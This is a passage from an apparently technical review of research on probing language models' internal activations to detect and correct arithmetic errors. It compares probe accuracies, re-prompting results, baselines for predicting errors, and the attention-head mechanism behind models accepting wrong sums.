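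The transfer is the stronger result because of how the researchers chose the steps. They took the first equation from each solution without errors and the first wrong equation from each solution with errors. Every correct example was a first step, while many wrong ones may have come later, where running totals are larger. A detector trained on these examples could learn to recognise late steps instead of errors. Training on plain sums rules this out, though the detector may still react to larger numbers. The best transferred detector's accuracy dropped to 72% when Gemma wrote its solutions in ordinary language.

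The researchers also used a detector to trigger corrections. When it flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the equation from the equals sign. Of 685 steps, the detector flagged 178 wrong ones and 22 correct ones. The best messages led the model to fix 21 of the 178, or 11.8%. If about half of the 685 steps were wrong, as in the set used for the probes, that is about 6% of all errors. Telling the model that the step was "definitely wrong" fixed fewer.

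With most messages, Gemma kept all 22 correct results, even when the message called the step incorrect. It also repeated most of its wrong results, so it may have kept the correct ones only because it tends to repeat its answers, not because it checked the sums.

### Probes for longer sums

*The Shape of Addition* repeated the probing on Qwen3-4B with sums of three 10-digit numbers. Logistic regression on the final layer, just before the fifth digit of the answer, gave these accuracies:

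| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model is about to write | 98.81% |
| Last digit of the raw sum | 98.60% |
| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| The correct digit | 94.85% |
| Whether the model's digit is correct | 82.41% |

Wen and colleagues see the low last figure as a sign that the model has no sharp error flag, only a gradual transition between clear and ambiguous cases. But the table doesn't establish this. If all the figures came from the same sums, comparing the probe for the model's digit with the one for the correct digit would reveal whether they differ at least

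100% − 1.19% − 5.15% = 93.7%

of the time. The information needed for an error detector of that quality would then be present. A logistic probe can't use it fully, because it adds up evidence for each digit separately and can't compare two digits with each other.

The figures may also come from different mixtures of sums, since Wen and colleagues balanced the data separately for each probe. The error detector's data presumably had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, while the data for the correct-digit probe probably had equal numbers of each digit and mostly right answers. Overall, the model wrote 86% of its digits correctly, so a probe for the correct digit could get a high score by reading only the model's own digit.

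In probes trained on every layer, both the correct digit and the model's own digit became readable at layer 24, after being close to chance in earlier layers. This is some evidence that the model doesn't usually compute the correct digit first and lose it later, because the correct digit should then have become readable earlier.

### Correcting digits with two probes

Wen and colleagues also tested whether internal signals can correct the model's answers. They used the same two probes as in their ablation, one for the last digit of the raw sum, r̂, and one for the carry potential, Φ̂. Because the second is imprecise, the full method allows every carry that results from rounding down a value between Φ̂ − δ and Φ̂ + δ. If the model's digit equals r̂ plus one of these carries (ignoring tens), it stays. Otherwise, the method replaces it with

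s_new = (r̂ + ⌊Φ̂⌋) mod 10

In the earlier example, where the model wrote 1315289000060 instead of 1315288899060, the first wrong digit was a 9 in a column with a raw sum of 18. With δ = 0.1, an estimated potential of 0.85 allows only a carry of 0, so the method changes the 9 to the correct 8. An estimate of 0.92 allows a carry of 0 or 1 because its range extends to 1.02, so the method keeps the 9.

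The table compares this consistency check with a simpler method that always writes the digit a probe reads as correct.

| Method, Qwen3-4B | Digits correct | Wrong digits corrected | Correct digits kept | Whole sums correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | – | – | 28.1% |
| Probe for the correct digit | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% | 30.0% |
| Consistency check, δ = 0 | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% | 23.2% |
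| Consistency check, δ = 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% | 32.4% |

This is better evidence than accuracy on selected errors, because the probes had to correct wrong digits without changing too many right digits, which were much more common, to wrong ones. It suggests that the activations contain some information about the correct digit that the model didn't use.

The result doesn't show that two independent internal signals are needed. In Qwen3-8B, on sums of three 12-digit numbers, the probe for the correct digit raised whole-sum accuracy from 56.3% to 64.4%, while the consistency check with δ = 0.1 reached only 57.1%. Both methods use probes trained on correct values, although Wen and colleagues argue that the consistency check relies on the model's internal coherence and the simpler correct-digit probe on outside supervision.

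The check also fixed few of the errors it was designed for. At the fifth digit, it fixed 96 of 657 off-by-one errors (15%) and 12 of 48 other errors (25%). This is unsurprising because off-by-one errors are most common near a carry threshold, where a δ of 0.1 usually permits the model's digit.

### Different results from asking again

For comparison, Wen and colleagues tried re-prompting too, with very different results from model to model.

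| Model | Task | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (Sun and colleagues) | Steps in word problems | 11.8% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Three 10-digit numbers | 17.57% | 91.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | Three 12-digit numbers | 8.43% | 93.79% |
| Qwen3-4B | Three 10-digit numbers | 0.08% | 99.98% |

Of the three models, only Qwen3-4B barely responded to re-prompting. The other two models' results fall on either side of Sun and colleagues' 11.8%, so re-prompting doesn't seem to fail on long sums in general.

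Sun and colleagues counted only errors that the detector had flagged, while Wen and colleagues counted all wrong digits, including those their probe missed. Sun and colleagues also had the model recompute the whole result. Wen and colleagues instead interrupted the answer in the middle of a number, repeated the sum and the digits written so far, and had the model write just the next digit. This gave the model almost the same problem as before, so a model that always picks its most likely token may well repeat its choice. Wen and colleagues suggest that stored vectors from the first attempt also lead the model to repeat its error.

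The figures for Qwen3-4B seem inconsistent, however. Re-prompting lowered the model's overall digit accuracy from 86.26% to 79.90%, which can't happen if 99.98% of correct digits stayed correct. Either the two measures count different digits or one of the figures is wrong.

### Ambiguity without an error flag

If a model determines a carry by rounding a noisy estimate, it has no separate step to detect errors. It has only the estimate, whose distance from the threshold indicates how likely the carry is to be wrong. If all true potentials are about equally likely, the probability of error falls with this distance just as it does with the true potential's distance from the threshold. For σ = 0.05, it falls from 50% at the threshold to 2% at a distance of 0.1.

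A detector that uses only the estimate can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one at the same distance from a threshold. But on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it can still reach 91% accuracy. If it flags every digit whose estimate lies within about 0.09 of a threshold, it catches 96% of the errors and wrongly flags 14% of the correct digits. An error detector can therefore exceed 90% accuracy even if the model doesn't represent the correct answer or the fact that it is about to make a mistake.

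Correcting an error is harder than predicting one. The chance of a wrong carry never exceeds 50%, so changing the digit wouldn't help on average, however close the estimate is to the threshold. The successful corrections in Qwen3-4B must therefore use other information. The activations may contain a better estimate than the one the model uses. Alternatively, the model's errors may be partly systematic, for example because of a bias toward carrying in certain columns, and the probe may have learned to correct for that bias.

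### Simpler ways to predict errors

The final vector determines the output probabilities, so a probe should be compared with those probabilities before it is credited with finding hidden knowledge. When two neighbouring digits have probabilities of 52% and 47%, the probabilities alone show that the answer is risky. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report how well output probability predicts errors.

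Another baseline predicts errors from the operands alone. Under the noise formula with σ = 0.05, a program that flagged every digit whose true carry potential is within 0.1 of a threshold would also reach about 91% accuracy on equal numbers of right and wrong digits. This program would be useless as a safeguard, because with access to the operands it could simply add them. But a probe that does no better may have learned only to recognise hard columns.

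The presence of a close carry poorly predicts whether the whole answer is wrong, because nearly every 50-digit sum contains one. The number of close carries is more informative, since each additional one raises the risk of an error under the independent-error formula that Bie and colleagues tested.

Closeness to a threshold would help less in predicting multiplication errors, since Bolton and colleagues found no peaks in multiplication. The number of columns that produced a carry, a cruder measure, did predict errors. Their models were most accurate when no column produced a carry, less accurate with one or two, and least accurate with more. The exception was the largest products, where there were too few problems without carries to compare.

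Studies of other tasks have reached different conclusions about how much internal signals improve error prediction. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher risk score than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline from the prompt, the answer, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Adding hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B raised the AUROC by only 0.002 to 0.004 when the models recalled cybersecurity identifiers, although the hidden states alone predicted errors well. The gain on multiple-choice questions was 0.03 to 0.06.

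Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a much larger advantage for probes in written solutions to mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.68 for the probability of the text and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. This is weak evidence about direct answers, because the probability of a long solution depends on hundreds of word choices, while the probability of a single digit reflects the carry decision itself.

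The probe was also weaker for the four other models tested on new problems, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, reached 0.98, but only in cross-validation on 100 problems. It solved 33% of them, fewer than the 3B model, so some solutions may have been marked wrong because they were cut off or badly formatted. A probe could detect these flaws without detecting any mathematical error.

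Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the signal to improve the model's answers. Pushing activations away from the error direction changed accuracy by −6 to +4 percentage points, and asking the model to revise flagged solutions didn't help either. They conclude that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them. This is consistent with the detector measuring uncertainty, which can show that an answer is likely to be wrong without showing the right one.

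### Why models accept wrong sums

A model can also fail to notice an error that is already in the text, even when it can do the calculation. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four small models to judge whether given solutions to short word problems were valid. The sums had single-digit operands and two-digit results, such as 5 + 8 = 13. All four models could compute every result correctly.

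The models could often detect an error when two numbers in the solution disagreed, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They mostly failed when the same wrong number appeared in both places. Given one right solution and one wrong solution of this kind, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both correctly only 12.39% of the time. Random verdicts would give 25%, so the model was strongly biased towards accepting solutions.

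The researchers traced this to "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that give high weight to matching digits in the result and the final answer. They respond to whether the two numbers agree, not whether the sum is right. When the researchers replaced the activations of six such heads with those from a solution whose numbers disagreed, the model could detect many of the errors it had missed. Replacing the activations of six other heads didn't have this effect.

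Probes could read the correct result only in layers after those that do the comparison. A layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, even when it attends to earlier tokens. A check in layer 12 therefore can't use a result that first appears in layer 22.

Bertolazzi and colleagues copied the layer-22 vector from the first digit of the stated result and added it to the layer-1 vector of the second digit. In "5 + 8 = 16", the vector at the 1 should already contain the model's prediction for the next digit, 3. Adding it at the 6 lets the later layers compare the 3 with the 6. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the errors the model could already detect. This is good evidence that the model had the right result but computed it too late for its own check.

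The sums in this study were far easier than those on which models make carrying errors. For a long sum, the model may not have the right result in any layer. When it answers directly, it also can't go back and change a digit if a later column produces a carry.
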